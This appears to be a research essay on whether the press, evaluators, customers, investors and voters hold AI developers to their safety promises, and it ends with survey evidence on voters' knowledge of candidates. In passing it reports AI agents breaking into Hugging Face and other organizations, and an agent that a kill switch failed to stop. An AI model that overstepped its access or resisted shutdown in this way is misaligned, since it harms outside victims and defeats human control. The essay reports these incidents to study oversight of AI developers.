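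Other restrictions limit what evaluators can learn from OpenAI's employees and their messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), another NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

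In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap for safety promises. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, a smaller task than the broad survey it had proposed. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. The studies are useful, but they would not necessarily reveal that OpenAI had skipped a test it had promised to run.

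OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It has agreed with Transluce to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027. Altman's pledge had no deadline, and OpenAI has not withdrawn it, so it is too early to call the pledge broken. That will be much harder to argue if the 2027 assessments are as narrow as the first ones.

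Several things besides the press could explain why OpenAI went ahead with the pilot. Anthropic had let outsiders in first, and OpenAI would have looked worse by comparison if it had not followed. At the end of September, both companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. OpenAI said that the pilot supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro takes this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI's statement does not go that far. The accord and California's lawsuit both came after the original pledge, so they cannot explain why OpenAI made it, but they may explain why OpenAI did not quietly abandon it.

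### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, between the pledge and the pilot, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Wang had helped start a petition for slower AI development that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed.

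All three allege that the company's reasons were a pretext for punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR "was my job". Balesni said he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organizations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said the reason in her case was access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

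OpenAI denies the allegation. It told NPR that each of the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with reporters, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. Korbak believes that OpenAI really fired him for his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and OpenAI has not published details of what he is supposed to have done wrong. The thezvi blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons to withhold details about former staff. That is true, but a company that dismissed someone for a bad reason would also benefit from withholding them.

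The researchers' public letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. OpenAI's internal memo said the company strongly agreed. According to OpenAI, staff received the memo before the three researchers posted on social media, so the agreement did not begin as a response to their posts. But agreeing was easy, and thezvi points out that the company would have said the same whether or not it meant it.

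OpenAI's record since then is mixed. The three had feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it has not. The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, and the pilot contains such rules, though they mostly restrict contact. Korbak now calls Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back quietly.

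### Where reporters get their facts

Reporters discovered very little in any of these episodes without help from people who could see inside a company.

| Episode | Who supplied the main facts | What an outsider could have seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exit contracts | Former employees, some of whom leaked documents | That departing staff were oddly quiet |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nobody inside Google | That the model card was missing |
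| Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI, METR and Redwood | That somebody had attacked Hugging Face |
| Evaluator pledge | The evaluators, the dismissed employees and unnamed sources | The pledge and OpenAI's announcement |

Google's late card is the exception because Google had promised to publish something. For promises about what happens inside a company, accurate reporting depends largely on employees and evaluators, and each has their own limits.

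David Robinson's resignation shows how much an employee can add to press coverage. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express. That work left him well placed to compare the company's public documents with its conduct. In a late 2026 essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary.

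He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He argued that AI companies should work more like the nuclear and aviation industries, which build in redundancy before an accident. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he also cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

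A reader of the system cards that Robinson oversaw would not have learned that he thought the process was failing. But his criticism is hard to act on because he objects more to a culture than to a breach of any particular promise, and a reporter cannot measure a level of care. OpenAI could point to its pauses in response, and both sides could be right. He also had to leave to speak so freely, so he can no longer see what happens there. He wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace of work made this almost impossible.

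Other employees may draw a different lesson from the dismissals. Before he lost his job, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang says the message to those who remain is that they could be next if they raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its employees know only what the public knows, and some will decide that talking to an evaluator is not worth the risk. Future articles will then be less accurate, and no one will know which facts are missing.

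Evaluators can obtain facts that no single employee would dare to leak. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to measure how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. While the assessment was under way, Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

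A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), bears directly on a published commitment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A journalist without access to the company could not have raised that doubt with authority.

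Outside scrutiny may also have influenced Anthropic, and the order of events is consistent with this. Later in November, after METR published its findings, the company reportedly activated part of its safety policy, and at the end of the month it delayed training its next model. However, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had said on the day METR published that new safety and security measures were coming, so the company had begun planning at least some of them before the public read the findings.

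Readers have to take much of METR's work on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose that there were redactions. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers to speed up. Both reasons may be sincere, but a developer could give them for withholding almost anything it would prefer to keep private.

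Time is another limit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but the investigators acknowledged the problem themselves.)

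Finally, developers choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest. But a group may still soften its findings because it wants to be invited back. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which evaluators have the right to explain publicly what limits the developer imposed. Reporters can then write about a developer's refusal to show something, even when they cannot write about what was withheld.

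### The breaches that nobody found

We know about these episodes because somebody noticed them. A researcher refused to sign a contract, a public document was missing, a victim announced that it had been attacked, and a chief executive made his promise in front of the whole industry. None of them involves a test that a developer quietly skipped, or weak protection for a model that nobody has stolen yet. A list like this leaves out the breaches that nobody discovered, so it can't show how often developers break a promise without being caught.

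The events of 2026 show some of what had gone unnoticed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' earlier activity and notifying other organizations whose systems they had affected. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The 80 incidents in California's lawsuit are allegations, and many may be minor. But if Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, the public might have heard about few of these incidents, and much later.

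The list is also biased towards successes, because articles that change a company's behaviour become well known, while those the company ignores, like the coverage of GPT-4.1's missing system card, are soon forgotten. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, accuses OpenAI of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to lose interest.

A list of scandals also leaves out some successes. If a manager runs an expensive test because a newspaper might find out if it were skipped, there is no breach to report. Johnson could measure this kind of deterrence in workplace safety, but a list of scandals would not show it among AI developers.

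In a fairer test, researchers would list everything developers had promised by a certain date, then check each item, whether or not anyone had complained about it. Jiang and colleagues did this for corporate emissions targets, so they could count the failures that the press had missed. The AI Safety Index does something similar for published frameworks, and it shows that Mistral and Z.ai never produced theirs. Nobody can yet do the same for promises about internal testing or security, because outsiders would need the kind of access that OpenAI has so far declined to give.

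## Do customers leave developers that break safety promises?

Customers can leave an AI developer within a day if they dislike what it does. Many ChatGPT users did so in late February 2026, when OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon. But that dispute was about military use, so it is weak evidence of how customers would react if a developer skipped a promised test or withdrew a promise to pause.

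### What users say they would pay for

Surveys tend to exaggerate how much people care about safety, because respondents can say it matters without giving anything up. A choice experiment reduces this problem by making people choose between products at different prices. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports one conducted in June 2026 with 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou works for the company Profound and does not state who paid for the study.

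Six times, each person chose between two imaginary subscription plans or rejected both. The plans differed in price, whether human reviewers read the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou varied these independently, which makes it possible to calculate the price cut that would make up for each unwanted feature. Avoiding human reviewers was worth $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46, and avoiding training $2.97.

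None of the plans offered better safety testing or protection against catastrophic misuse, so the experiment doesn't measure what customers would pay for a safety commitment. People mostly paid for protection for themselves, and they valued it more when they had more to lose. Avoiding human reviewers was worth $9.45 a month to them for non-sensitive tasks and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

These purchases were hypothetical, however. More than 80% of the same people said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

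Ignorance may explain part of this gap. About 60% of users did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Those who knew used 0.34 more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, than otherwise similar people. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. Knowledge may not be the cause, since people who want to protect themselves have a reason to look up the policy. But if most users do not know what happens to their own conversations, very few can know what a developer has promised about biological weapons.

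Zou also found that people who use an assistant trust it more. Of Claude's users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but did not use it. Perhaps people who already trusted Claude were more likely to use it. But if using a product builds trust, users may come to trust a developer that breaks its safety promises, since they cannot tell when it skips a test.

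### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Late that day, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems.

Users reacted on Saturday. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% that day, to about four times Friday's number. Its downloads fell by 13%, while Claude's rose by 51%. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by 9%. This suggests that people were turning away from ChatGPT in particular, not from chatbots in general.

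The number of ChatGPT users changed much less. Its American daily users fell by 13% on Saturday, though some of that was probably the usual weekend dip. By early March the number was only 2% lower than a week before. Sensor Tower's percentages also make the two apps look closer in size than they were. ChatGPT had about 250 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. Claude had about 11 million on 2 March, according to Similarweb figures in ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention*.

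All these figures are outside estimates, and the firms that make them disagree. Singh (2026), in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*, cites Appfigures data in which Claude overtook ChatGPT in American downloads on Saturday. In Sensor Tower's data, this happened on Monday.

Cancelled subscriptions would be better evidence than deleted apps, but nobody outside OpenAI has a reliable count. The boycott campaign QuitGPT claimed a total of 2.5 million, which Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* describes as pledges to unsubscribe. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* calls them "engagements", a term that could cover almost any action. The evidence that people paid for Claude is slightly better. According to Lee, revenue from subscriptions bought in Claude's app rose by 28% on Friday and another 25% on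 Saturday.

The trigger was military use, not a broken promise about testing or pausing. Campaigners also objected to a $25 million donation that they said OpenAI's president and his wife had made to MAGA Inc., which supports Donald Trump. The uninstalls peaked on the day American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, so anger about the war may have added to them.

Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause that same week, on Tuesday, 24 February. By Saturday, Claude was the top app in the American App Store, at least partly because people admired Anthropic for keeping a different promise. The new users had certainly heard about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, over which the President was publicly attacking the company, but most had probably never heard of the pause commitment.

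By 2 March, Altman had conceded that the agreement looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI clarified the terms and kept the contract. Customers may have helped bring about the clarification, but OpenAI's staff had also objected, including a research scientist who wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it.

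### How long the effect lasted

ChatGPT was back at the top of the App Store by 9 March, according to TBPN Digest (2026). The ranking mostly reflects new downloads, so it is a poor guide to whether people stayed with Claude. The share of people who use each app every day is more useful, and Apptopia's monthly briefs, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), track it.

| Share of daily users among leading chatbot apps, 2026 | January | March | April |
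|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 10% | 13.1% |
| Gemini | About 25% | About 25% | About 25% |

Claude therefore kept its new users for at least two months and kept gaining more. It is much less clear how many of them came because of the Pentagon. ChatGPT's share had been almost 52% six months before March and had fallen every month since December. Fortune (2026) had already covered the decline on 5 February, three weeks before the agreement. Claude had also been climbing. It ranked 124th in the App Store in late January, and Anthropic then advertised it during the Super Bowl.

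Apptopia concluded in its March brief, which covered February, that Claude's success was largely due to a better product and advertising, and noted that fewer of its users were abandoning the app than seven months earlier. But Claude's daily users then grew by 167% in March, which is hard to explain by gradual improvement in the product. If the trackers are accurate, my best reading is that the dispute led many people to try Claude and they stayed because they liked it.

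OpenAI lost market share, but its user base did not shrink. By the end of May, ChatGPT had over 1.1 billion monthly users and Claude had 245 million, according to Sensor Tower figures in The American Bazaar. In Zou's survey that June, 58% of American users still relied mainly on ChatGPT, and 7% on Claude.

### Growth after bad news

Two other cases from 2026 are more relevant to safety promises. In both, the developer did something that should have worried safety-minded customers, and its business then grew. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year.

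| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | It withdrew its general promise to pause on 24 February | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
| Earlier figure | Run rate of $14 billion on 12 February | 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February |
| Later figure | Run rate of over $30 billion on 6 April | 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by late September |

We cannot tell from these figures whether customers cared, because nobody knows how fast either company would have grown if it had kept its promises. Suppose Anthropic's run rate would have reached $33 billion if it had kept its promise, but reached $31 billion because it did not. The revision would then have cost it $2 billion a year in revenue, even though its run rate would still have more than doubled.

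There is also no comparison case, which would be a company with the same models and publicity as Anthropic that had left its policy unchanged. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in February, and the Pentagon dispute brought it a wave of sympathetic attention three days after the revision. Either event could have hidden a loss of customers who cared about the pause commitment.

The OpenAI figures are even less informative. The earlier count is from five months before the attack, so all the growth could have happened before July. OpenAI also began releasing a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. A count of weekly users also gives the same weight to someone who asks one free question as to someone who pays every month. Only about a third of the ChatGPT users in Zou's survey had a paid plan. If some large businesses had moved their work elsewhere after the attack,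 the number of weekly users would barely have changed.

Neither company lost enough customers to stop its growth, and a developer that looks at these figures will not be very afraid of the next revision. Researchers could measure a smaller effect by comparing customers who had heard about the change with similar customers who had not.

### Why customers stay

In the Pentagon dispute, customers had almost everything they need to pressure a developer. The story was simple and widely covered, the two companies had made opposite choices, and switching took a few minutes. Most of these conditions will usually be missing when a developer breaks a safety promise.

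The biggest obstacle to leaving may be the lack of a better rival. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had 84% of the market at the end of May, according to Sensor Tower, and the developers of all three have weakened their pause commitments. Customers who left OpenAI over military use could switch to Anthropic, but those who leave over a pause commitment have no better option among the three.

Competing assistants also have different strengths. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of the coding tasks in Zou's survey, far above its overall share. Even after a serious safety lapse, a programmer who depends on Claude may complain but keep using it.

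Switching is probably easier for individuals. Four in five users had already tried a second assistant, and 43% used different ones for different tasks. Starting again elsewhere is inconvenient because an assistant accumulates a person's conversations, preferences and files, but Anthropic had recently added a feature that imports a user's saved memory from another service. Someone whose employer pays for the assistant may not have a choice. Most people with a paid plan for Microsoft's Copilot have it through an employer, and only 28% pay for it themselves.

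The studies of polluters suggest that customers rarely punish companies for harming outsiders. Customers should be better at enforcing promises about harm to themselves. A company that gave an agent like the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra access to its files could lose those files, so it has a selfish reason to read the safety results and to leave if the developer lied about them.

### Large customers

Business customers have more leverage than individuals. One purchasing decision can move thousands of users, and a large buyer can ask for test results or write a safety promise into its contract, where a court can enforce it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites Conference Board figures showing that 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in their annual reports in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. However, warning investors about AI doesn't show that a company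 would leave a supplier, and Zou surveyed only individuals.

In the best-known case of a large customer leaving an AI developer, the Pentagon left Anthropic because the company kept its limits on how the military could use Claude.

The Pentagon was also slow to leave. It stopped using Anthropic's products in early October, eight months after designating the company a supply-chain risk, according to a BBC report relayed in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). It had planned to finish by the end of August but needed longer because several of its systems relied on Claude, including a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were still moving the classified work in September. Since leaving took the Pentagon eight months, even with its money and determination, an ordinary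 company is unlikely to switch developers over a late system card.

Large customers can put a lot of pressure on a developer, but they use it to get what they want. A hospital may want stricter safeguards for patient data, but an army may want fewer, and one army took its business to Google, xAI and OpenAI.

### What investors do

Investors could punish a developer even if its customers stayed, but for most of the period since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price that would show this. Both were private throughout the events of that summer, and Anthropic listed its shares only shortly before its November delay. Google, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, but they are so large that a single AI failure may not move their share prices.

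Tianqi Jiang and three co-authors (a different team from the one that studied emissions targets) examined how investors react to AI incidents at other listed companies. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, who cite the work, they found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. This suggests that investors notice incidents and react partly to surprise.

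*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger short-term loss, averaging 21% relative to the shares' expected performance. But the sample was only five American financial firms, so one very bad week at one firm could account for much of the average. These firms also used AI in banking and did not build the most capable models.

Other research on AI and share prices does not measure what happens to a leading developer's value when it breaks a safety commitment. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to test whether investors demand higher returns on shares exposed to news about AI risks, and finds that the answer depends on the kind of risk. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares that tend to benefit from AI did especially well around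 the dates when companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic released major models. If investors reward releases, a developer that delays one to keep a promise may disappoint them.

Company filings give a clue to what such a study might find. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues took 1,901 incidents in which AI had caused harm and checked whether the company responsible had disclosed that type of risk beforehand or in its next filing. They used Claude models to classify the incidents and filings, and a human coder agreed with most of the labels in a sample.

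Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information or a security flaw, but for 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. The study's explanation is that an injured customer can sue or leave, whereas damage to the public rarely costs the company anything. The study measured what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost, so some companies may have kept quiet about expensive harms. But the gap persisted within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

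The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so investors, like customers, mostly depend on others to report them. Investors know even less about private developers, which do not have to make these filings. One of these, OpenAI, was linked to more of the recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic's listing will let researchers watch at least one leading developer's share price when bad news comes out, but they will need many more incidents, or many more listed developers, to distinguish a reputational penalty from an ordinary fall in the price.

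## How well do voters know where candidates stand?

Even voters who care a lot about AI can punish a politician for being lax with AI companies only if they know where that politician stands. Political scientists test this knowledge with candidate placement questions, which ask people in a survey where a candidate stands on an issue. Most of the evidence comes from American presidential elections, where candidates get far more attention than those running for Congress. Even there, roughly 40% to 60% of people fail a typical question.

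### A test during the pandemic

Voters should have found it easy to tell the presidential candidates apart on the coronavirus. By August 2020 it had closed schools and offices across the United States, and Joe Biden and Donald Trump disagreed about how to respond. For *Still Not Important Enough?*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) surveyed 3,704 American adults online from 19 to 22 August, asking where each candidate stood on fourteen issues. Three concerned the virus: requiring masks in public, closing non-essential businesses, and belonging to the World Health Organization. Respondents chose "agree", "disagree" or "neither agree nor disagree" for each candidate, and got credit if they placed Biden as more supportive than Trump.

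Only 39% did so on masks, 41% on closing businesses and 47% on the World Health Organization. Some of them were just lucky. A respondent could give one of three answers or skip the question for each candidate, which makes sixteen possible combinations. Three of these are correct, so someone who answered at random would be right 19% of the time. If everyone who did not know guessed at random, we can work out how many really knew about masks:

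share who knew = (39 − 19) / (100 − 19) = about 25%

The same correction gives about 27% for closing businesses and 35% for the World Health Organization.

People probably don't guess that randomly. About half of those who got the mask question wrong said that both candidates supported a requirement, and almost a quarter said that both were neutral. The 10% of respondents who got the order backwards provide another estimate of luck. If people who don't know the order are as likely to get it right as to reverse it, about 10 points of the 39% who got it right were luck, and 29% knew. The two estimates are close, so the exact assumption doesn't matter much.

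The three-point scale may have made the question too strict. Trump ridiculed masks but once called them "patriotic", and a respondent who thought that both men supported masks, Biden much more strongly, had no way to say so. But the scale cannot explain why only 40% to 50% of people placed the candidates correctly on abortion, which had divided American politics for decades. The positions could be learned, since people who did well on the other policy questions typically placed the candidates correctly more than 90% of the time.

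Respondents did best on Trump's border wall and on repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, both of which party leaders had been arguing about for years. The virus issues ranked in the middle, so voters had learned no more about candidates' positions on a crisis that disrupted almost everyone's life than on an ordinary political dispute.

Respondents who had lost a close friend or relative to the virus knew even less, with 34% placing the candidates correctly on masks, compared with 40% of everyone else. Guntermann and Lenz do not claim that bereavement made people less informed, because the virus did not affect people at random. After adjusting for demographic differences, they found no sign that these were hiding a positive effect of bereavement on knowledge.

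This ignorance seems to have mattered for the election. About three-quarters of voters favoured strong measures against the virus, yet 40% of them supported Trump. Among people who had placed the candidates correctly on at least two of the three virus issues, support for Trump was nearly 100% for those most opposed to strong measures and nearly zero for those most in favour. Among the less informed, it ranged only from about 90% to about 60%.

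Informing the second group might not have changed its votes. Guntermann and Lenz acknowledge that some of Trump's supporters may have learned that he disliked masks and then adopted his view, which would make well-informed voters look as if they had chosen a candidate based on the issue. Still, many people who wanted strong measures supported Trump without realizing that he favored them less than Biden did. A politician who opposed popular rules for AI companies could likewise keep the votes of people who wanted those rules but didn't know the politician's position.

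### Other elections

Political scientists have long known that many voters don't know where candidates stand. *The American Voter* (Campbell, Converse, Miller and Stokes, 1960), a founding work on American elections, used this as part of its case that most people do not choose a president by comparing policies. The public did no better in later surveys by the American National Election Studies, an academic project. Between 1972 and 2012, on average somewhat less than half of respondents could correctly order both the two candidates and the two parties on an issue, according to *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019).

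Other surveys have found that voters know more. For Pew Research Center's *What Voters Know about Campaign 2012* (2012), interviewers described a position and asked whether Barack Obama or Mitt Romney held it. The table's last column applies the second correction for luck, which subtracts the people who named the wrong candidate.

| Position | Survey | Right | Wrong way round | Right, minus luck |
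|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama would raise taxes on income over $250,000 | Pew Research Center, 2012 | 68% | 7% | 61% |
| Obama would let many immigrants brought illegally as children stay | Pew Research Center, 2012 | 66% | 1% | 65% |
| Romney opposes same-sex marriage | Pew Research Center, 2012 | 60% | 12% | 48% |
| Romney would restrict abortion in most cases | Pew Research Center, 2012 | 54% | 13% | 41% |
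| Biden supports a mask requirement more than Trump does | Guntermann and Lenz, 2020 | 39% | 10% | 29% |

Part of the gap exists because the surveys sampled different groups. The 2012 figures are for registered voters, while the 2020 sample included people who did not plan to vote. Pew Research Center also interviewed 239 unregistered adults, and only 31% of them knew Romney's position on abortion. Since unregistered people cannot vote, surveys of all adults make the electorate look less informed than it is. The 2012 question was also easier, because respondents only had to match one position to one name.

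The most extensive recent evidence is similar. Between 18 September and 3 October 2024, YouGov (2024) ran eight polls, each of about 1,000 registered voters, on 128 policies from that year's presidential campaign. On average, 60% of voters linked Kamala Harris's policies to her, and 59% linked Donald Trump's to him. Another 23% said they were not sure.

These averages hide large differences between policies. Eight in ten voters knew that Harris wanted to restore the abortion rights Americans had under *Roe v. Wade*. But when YouGov described her proposal to limit border crossings once more than 5,000 migrants a day were trying to enter unlawfully, most of each candidate's supporters thought it was Trump's. Voters seem to have relied on what each candidate was known for, which misled them when Harris departed from it.

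People do much worse when they have to remember a policy without help. Zilinsky, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Who has a policy that would benefit you?*, asked Americans to name a policy from each candidate that would improve their own lives. In August 2024, 34% could do so for Trump and 28% for Harris. These figures understate what people know, because they leave out anyone who remembered only policies they disliked. The survey also took place before Harris had published most of her plans.

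The results also depend on how strictly researchers judge the answers. When human coders classified the responses from 2016, 44% of people could name a policy area in which Trump would help them. When the researchers used language models to look for a specific policy, the share fell to 28.5%. Trump's figure was about ten points higher than Hillary Clinton's with either method, so the choice of method affected the measured level of knowledge much more than the gap between the candidates.

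Voters often feel better informed than these tests suggest. In July 2012, most voters told Pew Research Center that they already knew enough to form a clear impression of the candidates, but almost half could not identify Romney as the one who wanted to restrict abortion. Pew Research Center's *Expectations about Harris and Trump as president* reports that most voters in the 2024 campaign thought both candidates had made their abortion plans clear. Nobody checked whether those voters had understood the plans.

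### Projection

Voters who do not know a candidate's position often assume it matches their own. Political scientists call this projection when the voters like the candidate. In August 2020, 56% of Trump's voters thought he agreed with requiring masks in public. For each of the three virus policies, the overwhelming majority of people who favoured it thought their preferred candidate did too, while very few of those who opposed it thought their candidate favoured it.

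Another possible explanation is that voters learned their candidate's view and adopted it. That may account for some of the agreement, but it cannot explain why so many of Trump's voters were wrong about where he stood.

Some of Trump's voters may also have known his position and preferred not to admit it in a survey. To test whether ignorance explained all the wrong answers, Guntermann and Lenz looked at the fifth of respondents who knew most about the candidates' positions on issues other than the virus. In this group, 96% of Biden's voters and 86% of those who supported neither man placed the candidates correctly on masks, but only 63% of Trump's voters did. Because these respondents were well informed, some of the Trump voters who answered wrongly had probably either persuaded themselves that he agreed with them or answered to protect him.

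People can make the opposite mistake about a candidate they dislike. In 2024, several of Trump's health proposals, including one to fund research into chronic disease, appealed to Harris's supporters, but far more of them credited these proposals to Harris than to Trump. YouGov found that both candidates were somewhat less likely to get credit for their more popular policies, and suggests that this mistake is the reason.

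Projection makes it hard for voters to hold a politician accountable on AI. A voter who wants strict AI rules and likes a senator for other reasons may assume that the senator wants strict rules too. The senator can then oppose those rules without losing the voter's support, unless someone makes the senator's position too clear for supporters to miss.

### Vague candidates and distracted reporters

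Candidates can encourage this mistake by being vague. *Rhetorical Convergence and Issue Knowledge in the 2000 Presidential Election* reports that George W. Bush and Al Gore described their policies in ways that were hard to tell apart, and that public awareness of their positions was extremely low. This hurt Gore more, because his positions were more popular and many voters did not realize they agreed with him. The paper interprets the result partly as a success for Bush, who had tried to blur the differences.

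The candidate with the less popular position therefore has a good reason to keep quiet about it. This would be easy on AI, because nearly any politician can promise to support both innovation and safety, and each voter can focus on the one they prefer.

Voters knew more in 2004, at least by the end of the campaign. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Voters Have Much to Learn From Debates* reported that shortly before that year's debates, most adults still did not know which candidate wanted to let workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Social Security is the public pension system, so this affected nearly everyone. Kate Kenski, an analyst on the survey, blamed the candidates for not stressing their views and the media for focusing on character and who was winning (Fox News' *Voters Unsure of Presidential Positions*).

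*Issue Knowledge and Perceptions of Agreement in the 2004 Presidential General Election* found, however, that the debates and press coverage had provided the answers to the three questions that people answered worst after the election. Voters' mistakes again helped Bush, this time against John Kerry. On all four issues tested, more people thought they agreed with Bush than actually did.

Voters do learn something about candidates' positions during a campaign. The Annenberg researchers asked about these positions again in January and February 2008, while the parties were still choosing their nominees. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directed the centre, said that the public had become more aware of the differences as the campaign went on but still had "a way to go" (Roll Call's *How Much Did Voters Know About The Candidates And Their Stands?* (2008)). Some voters in the August 2020 survey may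 therefore not have paid much attention yet.

### Do voters have settled views of their own?

Knowing a candidate's position is useful only to voters who have their own view to compare it with. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. This finding is separate from the share who know where the candidates stand, though the two are closely related.

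They studied surveys that interviewed the same people twice, usually several years apart. One asked Americans about four economic issues in 1972 and again in 1976. Among the 8% of respondents who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues both times, the correlation between their earlier and later views was 0.88. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that they did not predict them at all. Among the 35% who did not place the candidates correctly both times on any of the issues, the correlation was only 0.36.

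Political scientists disagree about what unstable answers mean. Some attribute them mostly to flaws in the surveys. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could make people with firm opinions look inconsistent, and Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder showed in 2008 that answers become much more stable when researchers average several questions on the same subject.

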